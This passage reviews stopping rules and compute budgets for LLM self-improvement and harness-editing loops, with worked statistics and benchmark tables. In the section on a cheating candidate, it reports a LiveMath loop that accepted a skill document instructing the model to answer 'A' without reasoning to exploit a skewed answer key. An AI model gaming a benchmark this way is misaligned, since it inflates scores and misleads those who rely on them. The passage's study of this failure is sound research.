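where the stake λ lies between 0 and ½. Wealth grows when candidates do worse than ε and shrinks when they do better. A new process starts with a wealth of 1 in every round. The alarm goes off, and the loop stops, when any of them reaches 1/δ.

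With 200 tasks, ε = 0.01, λ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. Each task that the candidate newly solves multiplies wealth by 0.802, each one it newly fails by 1.202, and each unchanged task by 1.002.

| Tasks improved | Tasks worsened | Wealth multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.49 |
| 6 | 10 | 2.42 |

Four rounds like the one in the last row bring the wealth to 34 and trigger the alarm. Now suppose a good first round, with 20 tasks improved and 4 worsened, comes before them.

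| Process started in | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| Round 2 | | 2.4 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 34.3 |
| Round 3 | | | 2.4 | 5.9 | 14.2 |
| Round 4 | | | | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Round 5 | | | | | 2.4 |

The process started in round 1 must first recover what it lost in the good round, and on its own it would not reach 20 until round 9. The process started in round 2 reaches 20 in round 5, so the method needs restarts.

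The same table determines which version to return. The process with the most wealth at the alarm started in round 2, so round 2 is the estimated change point, where worthwhile improvement ended. The method returns the incumbent from just before that round, the version produced in round 1.

The alarm may not go off if candidates change many answers without helping. If each candidate improves ten tasks and worsens ten, the net gain is zero but wealth hardly moves, however many such rounds follow. A smaller stake would let wealth grow, though slowly. In their main results, Yin and colleagues used an adaptive stake that rises when past candidates fell further short of ε and falls when their results varied more. When they averaged three fixed stakes instead, they found the same change point in all ten settings they compared, but the alarm went off up to four rounds later.

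### What the guarantee promises

If every candidate's expected gain is at least ε, the average number of rounds before a false alarm is at least 1/δ. This is because the wealth processes don't tend to grow under that condition, so each averages at most 1. There are t processes after t rounds, so their sum at the alarm averages at most the average number of rounds. That sum is at least as large as the largest process, which is at least 1/δ at the alarm, so the average number of rounds must be at least 1/δ.

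With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed average is 20 rounds before a false alarm, which is weak protection for a loop with a budget of 40. A detector with a 5% chance of a false alarm in every round would meet this guarantee and still stop 87% of 40-round runs early. The 5% limit applies to each process separately, so the chance of a false alarm by round 4 is at most 20%. Setting δ to 0.0025 raises the guaranteed average to 400 rounds but doubles the evidence needed for an alarm, measured in log wealth.

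The guarantee has three conditions besides the size of the gain:

- The loop must fix the stake before it sees the round's results, and use the same stake for every task in the round.
- Given the candidate and everything that happened before, the results on different tasks must be independent.
- The expected gain has to be the gain on the tasks in use, given everything the loop has already seen.

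Reusing the same selection tasks causes problems with the last of these. Because of the lock-in that Hu and Tang describe, a candidate that is truly two points better than the incumbent may have an expected measured gain of zero. The detector can then stop a loop that is still improving, even though its guarantee holds. And if the model always gives the same answer to the same task, nothing about the results is random once the candidate is known, so the independence condition is no longer meaningful. Using fresh tasks in each round would solve both problems but would require more labels.

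Under a separate guarantee, the error in the estimated change point shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The proof assumes a single fixed stake, so it doesn't cover the adaptive stakes used for the main results. It also assumes that improvement doesn't resume once it has ended.

### Results in editing loops

Yin and colleagues ran most of their tests on the skill-editing loop from *SkillOpt* (2026), which exports only the best document it has accepted. The runs below used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. SearchQA and GSM8K had 200 selection tasks and a budget of 40 rounds, while OfficeQA had 24 tasks and 16 rounds. Accuracy is measured on unseen test questions, and the interval is for the returned version's accuracy minus the full run's.

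| Task and model | Alarm round | Version returned | Tokens saved | Returned accuracy | Full-run accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | Round 1 | 91.6% | 82.43 | 82.00 | −1.10 to 1.96 |
| SearchQA, Qwen3-32B | 12 | Round 8 | 75.3% | 73.14 | 72.93 | −1.45 to 1.88 |
| SearchQA, GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | Round 2 | 68.9% | 80.07 | 81.07 | −2.08 to 0.08 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 | Round 1 | 89.8% | 97.40 | 98.20 | −1.91 to 0.31 |
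| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 8 | Round 1 | 84.5% | 94.20 | 95.80 | −3.35 to 0.15 |
| GSM8K, GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 | Round 1 | 92.6% | 94.60 | 95.80 | −2.86 to 0.46 |
| OfficeQA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8 | Round 4 | 48.4% | 32.56 | 33.72 | −8.72 to 6.39 |

Every interval includes zero, and Yin and colleagues call the accuracy comparable. But on GSM8K, all three models scored lower when stopped early. Pooling those runs as if they were independent gives a loss of about 1.1 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.9. Another GSM8K run, with 100 selection tasks, gained 0.4 points from stopping early. Including it reduces the pooled loss to 0.6 points, with an interval that just reaches zero. A small loss is likely on this task, though it may be worth accepting to save more than 80% of the tokens.

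The OfficeQA result is much weaker evidence about accuracy. The difference of 1.16 points is two of the 172 test questions, and the interval includes a loss of almost nine points. But stopping saved more tokens on OfficeQA than on any other test. The 100 million tokens saved, out of 207 million in the full run, are almost four times what the same model used for the entire SearchQA run.

The detector also worked with GEPA, which chooses its prompts differently. It stopped optimization at round 5 on SearchQA and round 6 on GSM8K, saving an estimated 74% and 66% of the tokens with almost no change in test accuracy.

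Halving the selection set to 100 tasks delayed the alarm from round 4 to round 6 on SearchQA and from round 4 to round 5 on GSM8K. Each round used less compute, so the total compute up to the alarm stayed about the same on SearchQA and fell by a third on GSM8K. The settings ε and δ affected when the loop stopped more than which version it returned. Varying ε from 0.002 to 0.05 and δ from 0.01 to 0.10 moved the SearchQA alarm between rounds 3 and 10, but the change point was always round 2.

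### Missing comparisons

All of these savings are relative to running the full budget, which is a weak baseline. Yin and colleagues didn't compare their detector with patience. A patience of three rounds would also have stopped the first SearchQA run at round 4, if rounds 2 to 4 set no new best.

Even a fixed budget of one round would have done well. The detector raised an alarm in 12 settings, counting the smaller selection sets, GEPA and a run on a maths benchmark called LiveMath, and in seven of those settings it returned the version from round 1. Its advantage is clearest for Qwen3-32B on SearchQA, where it let the loop continue long enough to return the version from round 8.

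On SpreadsheetBench, the detector raised no alarm in 16 rounds as selection accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70%, with gains as late as round 11. This is some evidence that it doesn't stop runs that are still improving, but we can't learn much from it about how well the detector detects the end of improvement. The two percentages are consistent with a selection set of 40 tasks. If the set was that size, candidates that changed nothing would have needed about 15 rounds to raise an alarm even at the highest stake, and only five rounds followed the last gains.

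By the same arithmetic, the alarm on OfficeQA's 24 tasks would have taken 25 rounds if results had not changed. It came at round 8, so the candidates must have been breaking tasks. At the highest stake, seven or eight broken tasks with none repaired are enough to trigger an alarm, so with small sets the method mostly detects harmful proposals rather than a lack of useful ones.

### A late candidate that cheated

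On LiveMath, with 18 selection tasks, the loop made one real improvement early and then stalled. In round 16 it accepted a skill document with an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning. The benchmark's correct answers were skewed towards A, so the selection score jumped. The detector had already raised its alarm at round 8 and returned the version from round 1.

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't recognise cheating. It stopped the loop because improvement had ended, and the cheat happened to come later. If the same document had appeared in round 3, the detector would have counted it as an excellent candidate, and the wealth of every running process would have dropped. Stopping early does give a loop fewer chances to find such a shortcut. A patience rule would have given the same protection if it had stopped the loop before round 16.

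### The latest, the best or an earlier version

Returning the latest version when a loop stops makes sense only if every round improved on the last. If a retraining loop has started to decline, the checkpoint with the best held-out score is clearly a better choice. In editing loops, the choice between the best-scoring version and the version from before the change point is less clear. The winner's curse or a flaw in the grader may have inflated the best score, but the earlier version lacks any small gains made after the change point.

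Test accuracy rarely shows which version to return. In the SearchQA run with DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy on 1,400 test questions didn't distinguish the round 1 version from the version that the full run selected. When two versions from an editing loop are that close, the earlier one is a sensible default because it usually has fewer instructions to review. If the later version seems several points better, comparing the two on tasks that the loop has never used can show whether the difference is real.

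### Why a loop has stalled

Stopping isn't the only response to a stall. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a loop that rarely proposes good changes from one that proposes them but lacks the evidence to accept them. The paper studies agents that edit their own prompts, tools and code, and defines reachability as the probability that one proposal fixes enough failed tasks while disturbing few that already work. If reachability is 2% and the loop tries one proposal per round, there is about a two-thirds chance that 20 rounds will pass without a good one.

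A strict acceptance rule can cause the same silence. Cai and colleagues' basic rule allows an average change of up to δ on tasks that already work (not the δ of the alarm) and treats all of it as a possible loss. It can accept nothing further once the expected score reaches

1 − (1 − failure rate) × δ − measurement error.

For tasks that are simply right or wrong, with δ at 5 points and a measurement error of 4, the rule can't confirm further improvement above an accuracy of about 91%, though better versions may exist. Measuring each candidate's actual losses on working tasks, instead of assuming the worst case, raises this limit.

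To find out which problem a loop has, developers can generate an extra batch of candidates from the current version and score them on more tasks than usual. If some are clearly better than the current version, the loop needs a larger selection set or a less strict acceptance rule. If none are, the method for writing proposals needs to improve, and more rounds of the same kind probably won't help.

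Self-improvement can also stall while the model could still learn more from the source material. In *StudyBench*, the best method raised Qwen3-8B from 0% to 7% on 90 olympiad physics problems. Without that training, the model solved every problem within eight attempts when given written hints based on the same textbooks. Chen and colleagues had selected the problems because the model could solve them with those hints, but it still solved 56 with hints from a different model. They attribute the poor results to the methods rather than the data or the compute. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models that wrote the hints had seen the solutions.

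### Adapting the detector to retraining

A retraining loop usually has no accept-or-reject step, so each checkpoint would have to serve as the candidate against the one before it, and the loop would have to save them all. The statistics are harder too. Retraining can change many answers in both directions, and those changes are noise to the detector. If the true gain is zero and two versions disagree on a share q of the tasks, the best fixed stake needs roughly

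2q × log(1/δ) / (n × ε²)

rounds to raise the alarm. With q at 20%, 500 tasks and δ = 0.05, that is 24 rounds for an ε of one point and 6 rounds for an ε of two points. Getting down to 6 rounds with an ε of one point takes 2,000 tasks.

A falling score speeds up detection, but perhaps not enough. Wang and colleagues' in-house loop lost about 1.2 points per round between rounds 4 and 8. At that rate, with 500 tasks and an ε of one point, the detector would need about five rounds after the peak to stop the loop, while a patience of two would need only two. The detector might also return a version from too early a round. Rounds 3 and 4 each gained only 0.7 points, less than ε, so by that threshold the worthwhile improvement ended after round 2, when the model was still 1.4 points below its peak.

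A round of retraining can take far more compute than a round of editing, which justifies a larger ε, and a larger ε is easier to test. Answering each task several times and comparing the averages would reduce the noise. Yin and colleagues leave scores other than right or wrong to future work, but their proof that wealth doesn't grow requires only that differences lie between −1 and 1, so it should carry over to averages. Testing checkpoints more often within a round would help less than it might seem, because ε has to shrink along with the interval and the evidence depends on the square of ε.

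Until someone tries this, the better-supported rule for retraining is patience, which means stopping after two or three rounds without a new best score on a few hundred held-out tasks and returning the checkpoint that scored highest.

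## Dividing a compute budget among rounds

Another round is worth running only while it improves accuracy more per unit of compute than the best alternative, which usually means stopping before accuracy peaks. This rule is hard to apply because measured gains are noisy, and a forecast from the first rounds fails if accuracy later declines. In several comparisons at equal budgets, sampling more answers did as well as running an editing loop.

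### What a round costs

Generating or reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per model parameter, and training on a token takes about six. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the first figure to estimate the compute used by model calls, leaving out prompt tokens that the server has already processed for an earlier call.

Suppose a loop has 2,000 questions of 200 tokens each, and the model writes eight 500-token answers to each question. The loop keeps one correct answer for each of 1,500 questions, trains the model once on those answers, and scores the new model on 500 held-out tasks, with four answers per task.

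| Step | Tokens (millions) | Operations per parameter (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the answers | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Grade them with the same model | 8.4 | 16.8 |
| Train on the kept answers | 1.05 | 6.3 |
| Evaluate the new model | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The round takes 25.3 million operations per parameter if answers are graded against an answer key, which requires almost no compute, and 42.1 million if the model grades itself. Generation takes an even larger share of the time than of the compute, since a model writes tokens one after another but can read many at once.

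*Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) gives the compute used in a round as c_g × N + c_t × n, where N is the number of answers generated, n is the number kept, and c_g and c_t are the compute needed to generate one answer and to train on one. N is much larger than n when the questions are hard. In the example, each kept answer takes about 6,200 operations per parameter if half of all attempts succeed, and about 104,000 if 1% do.

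Editing loops involve no training, so evaluation takes up a larger share of each round. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a round on coding tasks took about four hours, including 1.7 hours to evaluate candidates and 34 minutes to write them.

The total compute used across all rounds can be large. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a 15-round loop that edited an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools and code around the model. The loop used 143.7 million tokens, and no later version of the harness beat the first. A variant of the loop, which tested each edit only on the kind of task it targeted, used 107.8 million tokens and gained 13.6%. Its harness also used about 83,000 fewer tokens per task, so after about 1,300 tasks it would save as many tokens as the loop had used.

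### The marginal rule

The rule is to buy another round if

expected gain of the round / its cost > gain of the best alternative / its cost.

Suppose every round uses the same amount of compute and successive rounds gain 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 points, while an alternative would gain 1.5 points with the compute of one round. Round 3 is the first to gain less than the alternative, so the remaining compute should go to the alternative after round 2, even though the loop is still improving the model.

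| Use of four rounds' worth of compute | Total gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Four rounds | 7.5 |
| Two rounds, then the alternative twice | 9.0 |
| Two rounds, the alternative once, then round 3 | 8.5 |

The last row applies if the alternative works only once. The totals assume that the gains can be added together, which may not be true. The rule also uses only the next round's gain, so it would stop too soon on a loop that starts slowly, like Khalid and colleagues' architecture loop. For such a loop, the average gain over the next several rounds is a better basis for the decision.

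Comparing the alternatives also takes care. Doubling the answers per question from 8 to 16 adds about 63% to the compute for the example round, because evaluation compute stays the same and training compute barely changes. New labels mostly take people's time, so comparing them with compute requires converting both to money. A better verifier can improve every later round, so its estimated gain should include those improvements.

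In the example, voting over eight answers at answer time instead of sampling one adds about 7,000 operations per parameter to every question. If voting and another round would raise accuracy equally, voting uses less total compute for up to about 3,600 questions, and the round uses less beyond that.

Repeated sampling also has diminishing returns. *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?* (Bae, 2026) cites earlier work that found pass@k grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of samples. If going from one answer to two adds three points, going from two to four adds about three more but takes two extra answers instead of one. The user also needs some way to recognise the right answer.

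Within a round, moving too much of the budget from generation to review can make results worse. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared ways of dividing 10,000 tokens among writing code, running it and reviewing it. Splits that gave at least half the tokens to writing solved 14 of 15 tasks, while those that favoured review solved almost none. A small writing allowance may have cut programs off before they were finished, so this is only weak evidence against review in general.

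### How noise blurs the decision

With the noise Hu and Tang measured in their editing loops, a comparison on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 points at v = 0.1. If round 3's true gain is 1 point, its measured gain has a 36% chance of exceeding the alternative's 1.5-point gain. If its true gain is 2 points, its measured gain has the same chance of falling below 1.5. Both figures assume that the alternative's gain is known exactly, which is rarely the case.

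Cutting the error rate to 5% would take about 11,000 tasks. With the example's figures, scoring one model on that many tasks would use nearly twice as much compute as the round. That isn't worthwhile, because the wrong choice loses only half a point. Clear cases need far fewer tasks. On 500 tasks, a round that truly gains 4 points has only a 4% chance of showing a measured gain below 1.5 points.

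Averaging the gain over two rounds roughly halves the noise in the per-round estimate, but when gains are shrinking, the average overstates the next one. For example, if three rounds gain 4, 2 and 1 points, the average after the second round is 3 points per round, while the third round adds only 1.

### Forecasting from the first rounds

The decision in fact concerns a round that hasn't happened yet, so it requires a forecast. If gains shrink by a constant factor, as in the exponential curve that Sun and colleagues derived, two rounds are enough for a rough one. Let r be the second gain divided by the first. Then

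ceiling = latest score + latest gain × r / (1 − r).

With scores of 50, 54 and 56, r is 0.5 and the ceiling is 58. The forecast gains are 1 point for round 3 and 0.5 for round 4, so the marginal rule again gives two rounds. A small error in the last score changes the plan completely.

| Score after round 2 | r | Forecast ceiling | Rounds that gain more than 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.25 | 55.3 | 1 |
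| 56 | 0.50 | 58.0 | 2 |
| 57 | 0.75 | 66.0 | 4 |

Fitting the curve to three or four gains makes the forecast steadier, but by then the loop has already paid for those rounds.

Sun and colleagues recommend fitting the curve to a few early rounds and then buying enough rounds to bring the solver-verifier gap within a chosen distance ε of its limit. That takes

ln(δ/ε) / [k(α − β)]

rounds, where δ is the gap's initial distance from its limit. The formula ignores the price of a round. In the example above, the score starts eight points below its ceiling and takes three rounds to come within one point of it, but only two of those rounds are worth buying.

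In one version of the abstract of *Theoretical Modeling of LLM Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun and colleagues say they can predict the "ultimate power" of self-improvement from the first few epochs. The paper doesn't show how accurate such predictions are, because they fitted their curves to all ten rounds instead of fitting the early rounds and predicting the rest.

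The fit also predicts uncertainty rather than accuracy. On MATH, the two had a correlation of −0.90 or stronger for three of the four models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the correlation was about +0.17, so even a perfect forecast of its uncertainty would have been no use for predicting its accuracy.

The simple formula estimated the ceiling well for one loop described earlier and badly for another. Costello and colleagues' smaller Gemma model scored 41.9 at the start, 52.5 after round 1 and 56.0 after round 2. From those scores, the formula gives a ceiling of 57.7, and the model reached 57.6 after round 4. For the in-house loop that Wang, Li and colleagues ran for fifteen rounds, the formula gives a ceiling of about 59 from the scores after rounds 2, 3 and 4, but the score had already peaked at 43.0 and was about to decline.

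An exponential curve cannot predict that decline, however much early data it is fitted to. Even a good forecast therefore gives only an upper limit on the number of rounds to run, and a held-out score is still necessary after every round.

Other loops may follow different curves. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the first 30% of reinforcement-learning runs and found that they closely matched the rest. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) used the shape of one model's improvement curve to forecast a related model's scores on physical tasks. From five rounds, it predicted scores up to round 17 with an average error of 0.019, compared with 0.112 for assuming no further change. The result is promising, but it comes from a single pair of models and the baseline is weak.

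### Fewer large rounds or more small ones

In a lay summary of their ICML 2026 paper, Liu, Dong and colleagues say their theory can help plan sample budgets before a loop starts. Their guarantee improves with more questions per round and more attempts per question. It assumes that all rounds are the same size, so it can be used to compare different numbers of rounds, but not to decide whether later rounds should be larger.

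The table extends the earlier example, with γ = 0.1 and A = 0.2, to three ways of dividing a fixed pool of questions among rounds, and gives the guaranteed final accuracy for each. Larger rounds have a smaller A.

| Starting accuracy | Three rounds | Two rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 64% | 53% |
| 30% | 65% | 69% | 69% |

Using at least two rounds is better on hard tasks, because the first round improves the model enough for many more answers to pass the filter. At 30%, a second round does not improve the guarantee.

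The GSM8K experiments by Liu, Dong and colleagues with Qwen3-8B allow the same comparison on real scores. The model started at 27.5%.

| Total questions | More rounds | Fewer rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 23.5 (three of 600) | 28.4 (one of 1,800) |
| 2,400 | 27.3 (two of 1,200) | 28.7 (one of 2,400) |
| 3,600 | 28.1 (three of 1,200) | 29.1 (two of 1,800) |

Fewer, larger rounds scored higher each time, and they also need fewer evaluations. Extra attempts at the same questions helped less than extra rounds. One round of 2,400 questions with up to four attempts each scored 29.0, while three rounds with one attempt per question scored 30.7 for a similar amount of generation. For this model, then, compute was most useful for new questions, followed by new rounds and then repeated attempts. The evidence comes from one model on one dataset, and the last two differences in the table are only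 about a point.

Yang, Feng and colleagues argue that each round should use more data than the one before. In a simplified case with normally distributed data, each round shrinks the error left by earlier rounds by a constant factor, so an error caused by a small sample in round 1 mostly fades by the end, while one from the last round remains in full. The best schedule multiplies the amount of data by a constant factor each round. They also prove that if all rounds are the same size, a gap to the best possible reward can remain no matter how many rounds are run.

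They tested this by training Llama-3-8B on its own correct solutions to maths word problems of three difficulties.

| Data kept per round | Easiest | Middle | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.6 | 35.0 | 15.7 |
| Constant, best result | 64.0 | 41.7 | 18.8 |
| Growing linearly, best result | 64.2 | 40.8 | 19.2 |
| Doubling | 65.7 | 47.3 | 20.7 |

The doubling schedule scored highest on all three tests, but by a wide margin only on the middle one. The scores were measured at the end of each schedule, not at a common budget, and the researchers picked the doubling schedule from several they had tried. Starting small is also risky, since a first round of 600 questions lowered accuracy by six points in the Qwen3-8B experiments.

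A doubling schedule also changes the stopping point under the marginal rule. If gains halve each round while compute doubles, the gain per unit of compute falls to a quarter each round. With gains of 4, 2 and 1 points, round 2 yields only 1 point per unit, less than the alternative's 1.5, so the loop should stop after round 1. Doubling is worthwhile only if the larger rounds keep the gains from shrinking so fast.

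### Loops against repeated sampling

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared editing loops with repeated sampling on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each method got five attempts per task. Parallel sampling made five independent attempts with the original harness, and sequential refinement revised one attempt four times. Harness evolution used each round of attempts to edit one harness shared by all tasks, while harness scaling edited a separate harness for each task. The table gives the average success rate for three models, in percent.

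| Method | No unit tests | Unit tests, best of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, harness evolution was no better than a single attempt with the original harness, which scored about 68%. It did worse even though the comparison counted only attempts at the tasks and left out the compute used to analyse failures and write edits.

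In the setting with unit tests, the paper also compares a single attempt using the evolved harness, which scored 69.7%, to parallel sampling, which scored 82.0%. This comparison is less fair because parallel sampling makes five attempts and uses the tests to pick the best one.

Evolving a harness could still be worth the compute if the harness helped on new tasks, since it only has to be evolved once. To test this, Wang, Zhu and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using another 10 and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after evolution. With so few test tasks, a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

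Long games gave the opposite result. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, harness scaling raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5 within the same limit of 2,000 actions. The agents wrote tools for comparing screens and tracking routes, which they could reuse throughout a game. On five other games with a 12-hour limit, two models gained 13% and 8.5%. These gains come from adapting to one game at a time, so they don't show that a harness would work in another game.

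Results elsewhere are similarly mixed. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested loops that evolve programs in four domains, and random or sequential sampling matched or beat them in every domain at the same budget. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026), an evolved harness succeeded on 65.7% of household tasks in a text game, only two tasks more than the original harness, which succeeded on 64.2%. But *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved control programs for mobile networks, and the results kept improving up to the limit of 64 proposals, while plain prompting gained little after the first few.

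Xing and colleagues tested different ways of dividing a fixed number of model calls between successive generations and parallel samples on geometry problems. At 128 calls, the best split beat pure parallel sampling by up to 0.12 on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Choosing the best split after seeing the scores inflates that lead. For an eight-billion-parameter model on a problem of spacing points evenly, the lead shrank to 0.016 as the model's score approached the maximum.

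In one study, some runs stalled at a low score while others with identical settings did well. Spreading the calls over ten parallel runs, and giving more to those that scored well, raised average scores by 12.3% over the strongest existing method tested. This suggests starting several short loops instead of one long one, but how short is unclear. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026) found that runs of 10 to 20 iterations beat both single samples and runs of 30 at equal budgets. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) found that the best split changed with the task, the method and the total budget.

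### Stopping too early and too late

In the halving example, stopping one round too early and using that round's compute on the alternative loses half a point. Running two rounds too many loses 1.5 points, because those rounds add only 1.5 points and the alternative would have added 3 with the same compute.

Stopping early can lose more improvement when gains arrive late. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), extending the time for evolving harnesses from 24 to 48 hours further raised the scores of both models tested. The comparison didn't test other uses of the extra 24 hours, so it doesn't show that this was the best use of them. More compute doesn't reliably produce a better model. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where ten AI agents each trained a model, GPU-hours used had a correlation of −0.21 with people's ratings of the resulting models.

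Stopping late does the most damage when performance declines in later rounds and whoever runs the loop keeps the latest version. Saving every checkpoint avoids nearly all of that loss but doesn't recover the compute used after the peak. In Wang, Li and colleagues' in-house loop, 11 of the 15 rounds came after the peak, which is 73% of the compute if every round used the same amount.

Storing checkpoints costs little compared with the compute for training. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes, so fifteen checkpoints need about 210 gigabytes. Recovering the best checkpoint also requires a reliable held-out score for each one.

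A team can reverse an early stop if it has saved the loop's checkpoints, question pool and optimiser state. It can run two or three rounds, try another use for the remaining compute, and resume the loop if that disappoints. Compute used on an unnecessary round can't be recovered, so pausing the loop is the safer choice when the two options look about equal.
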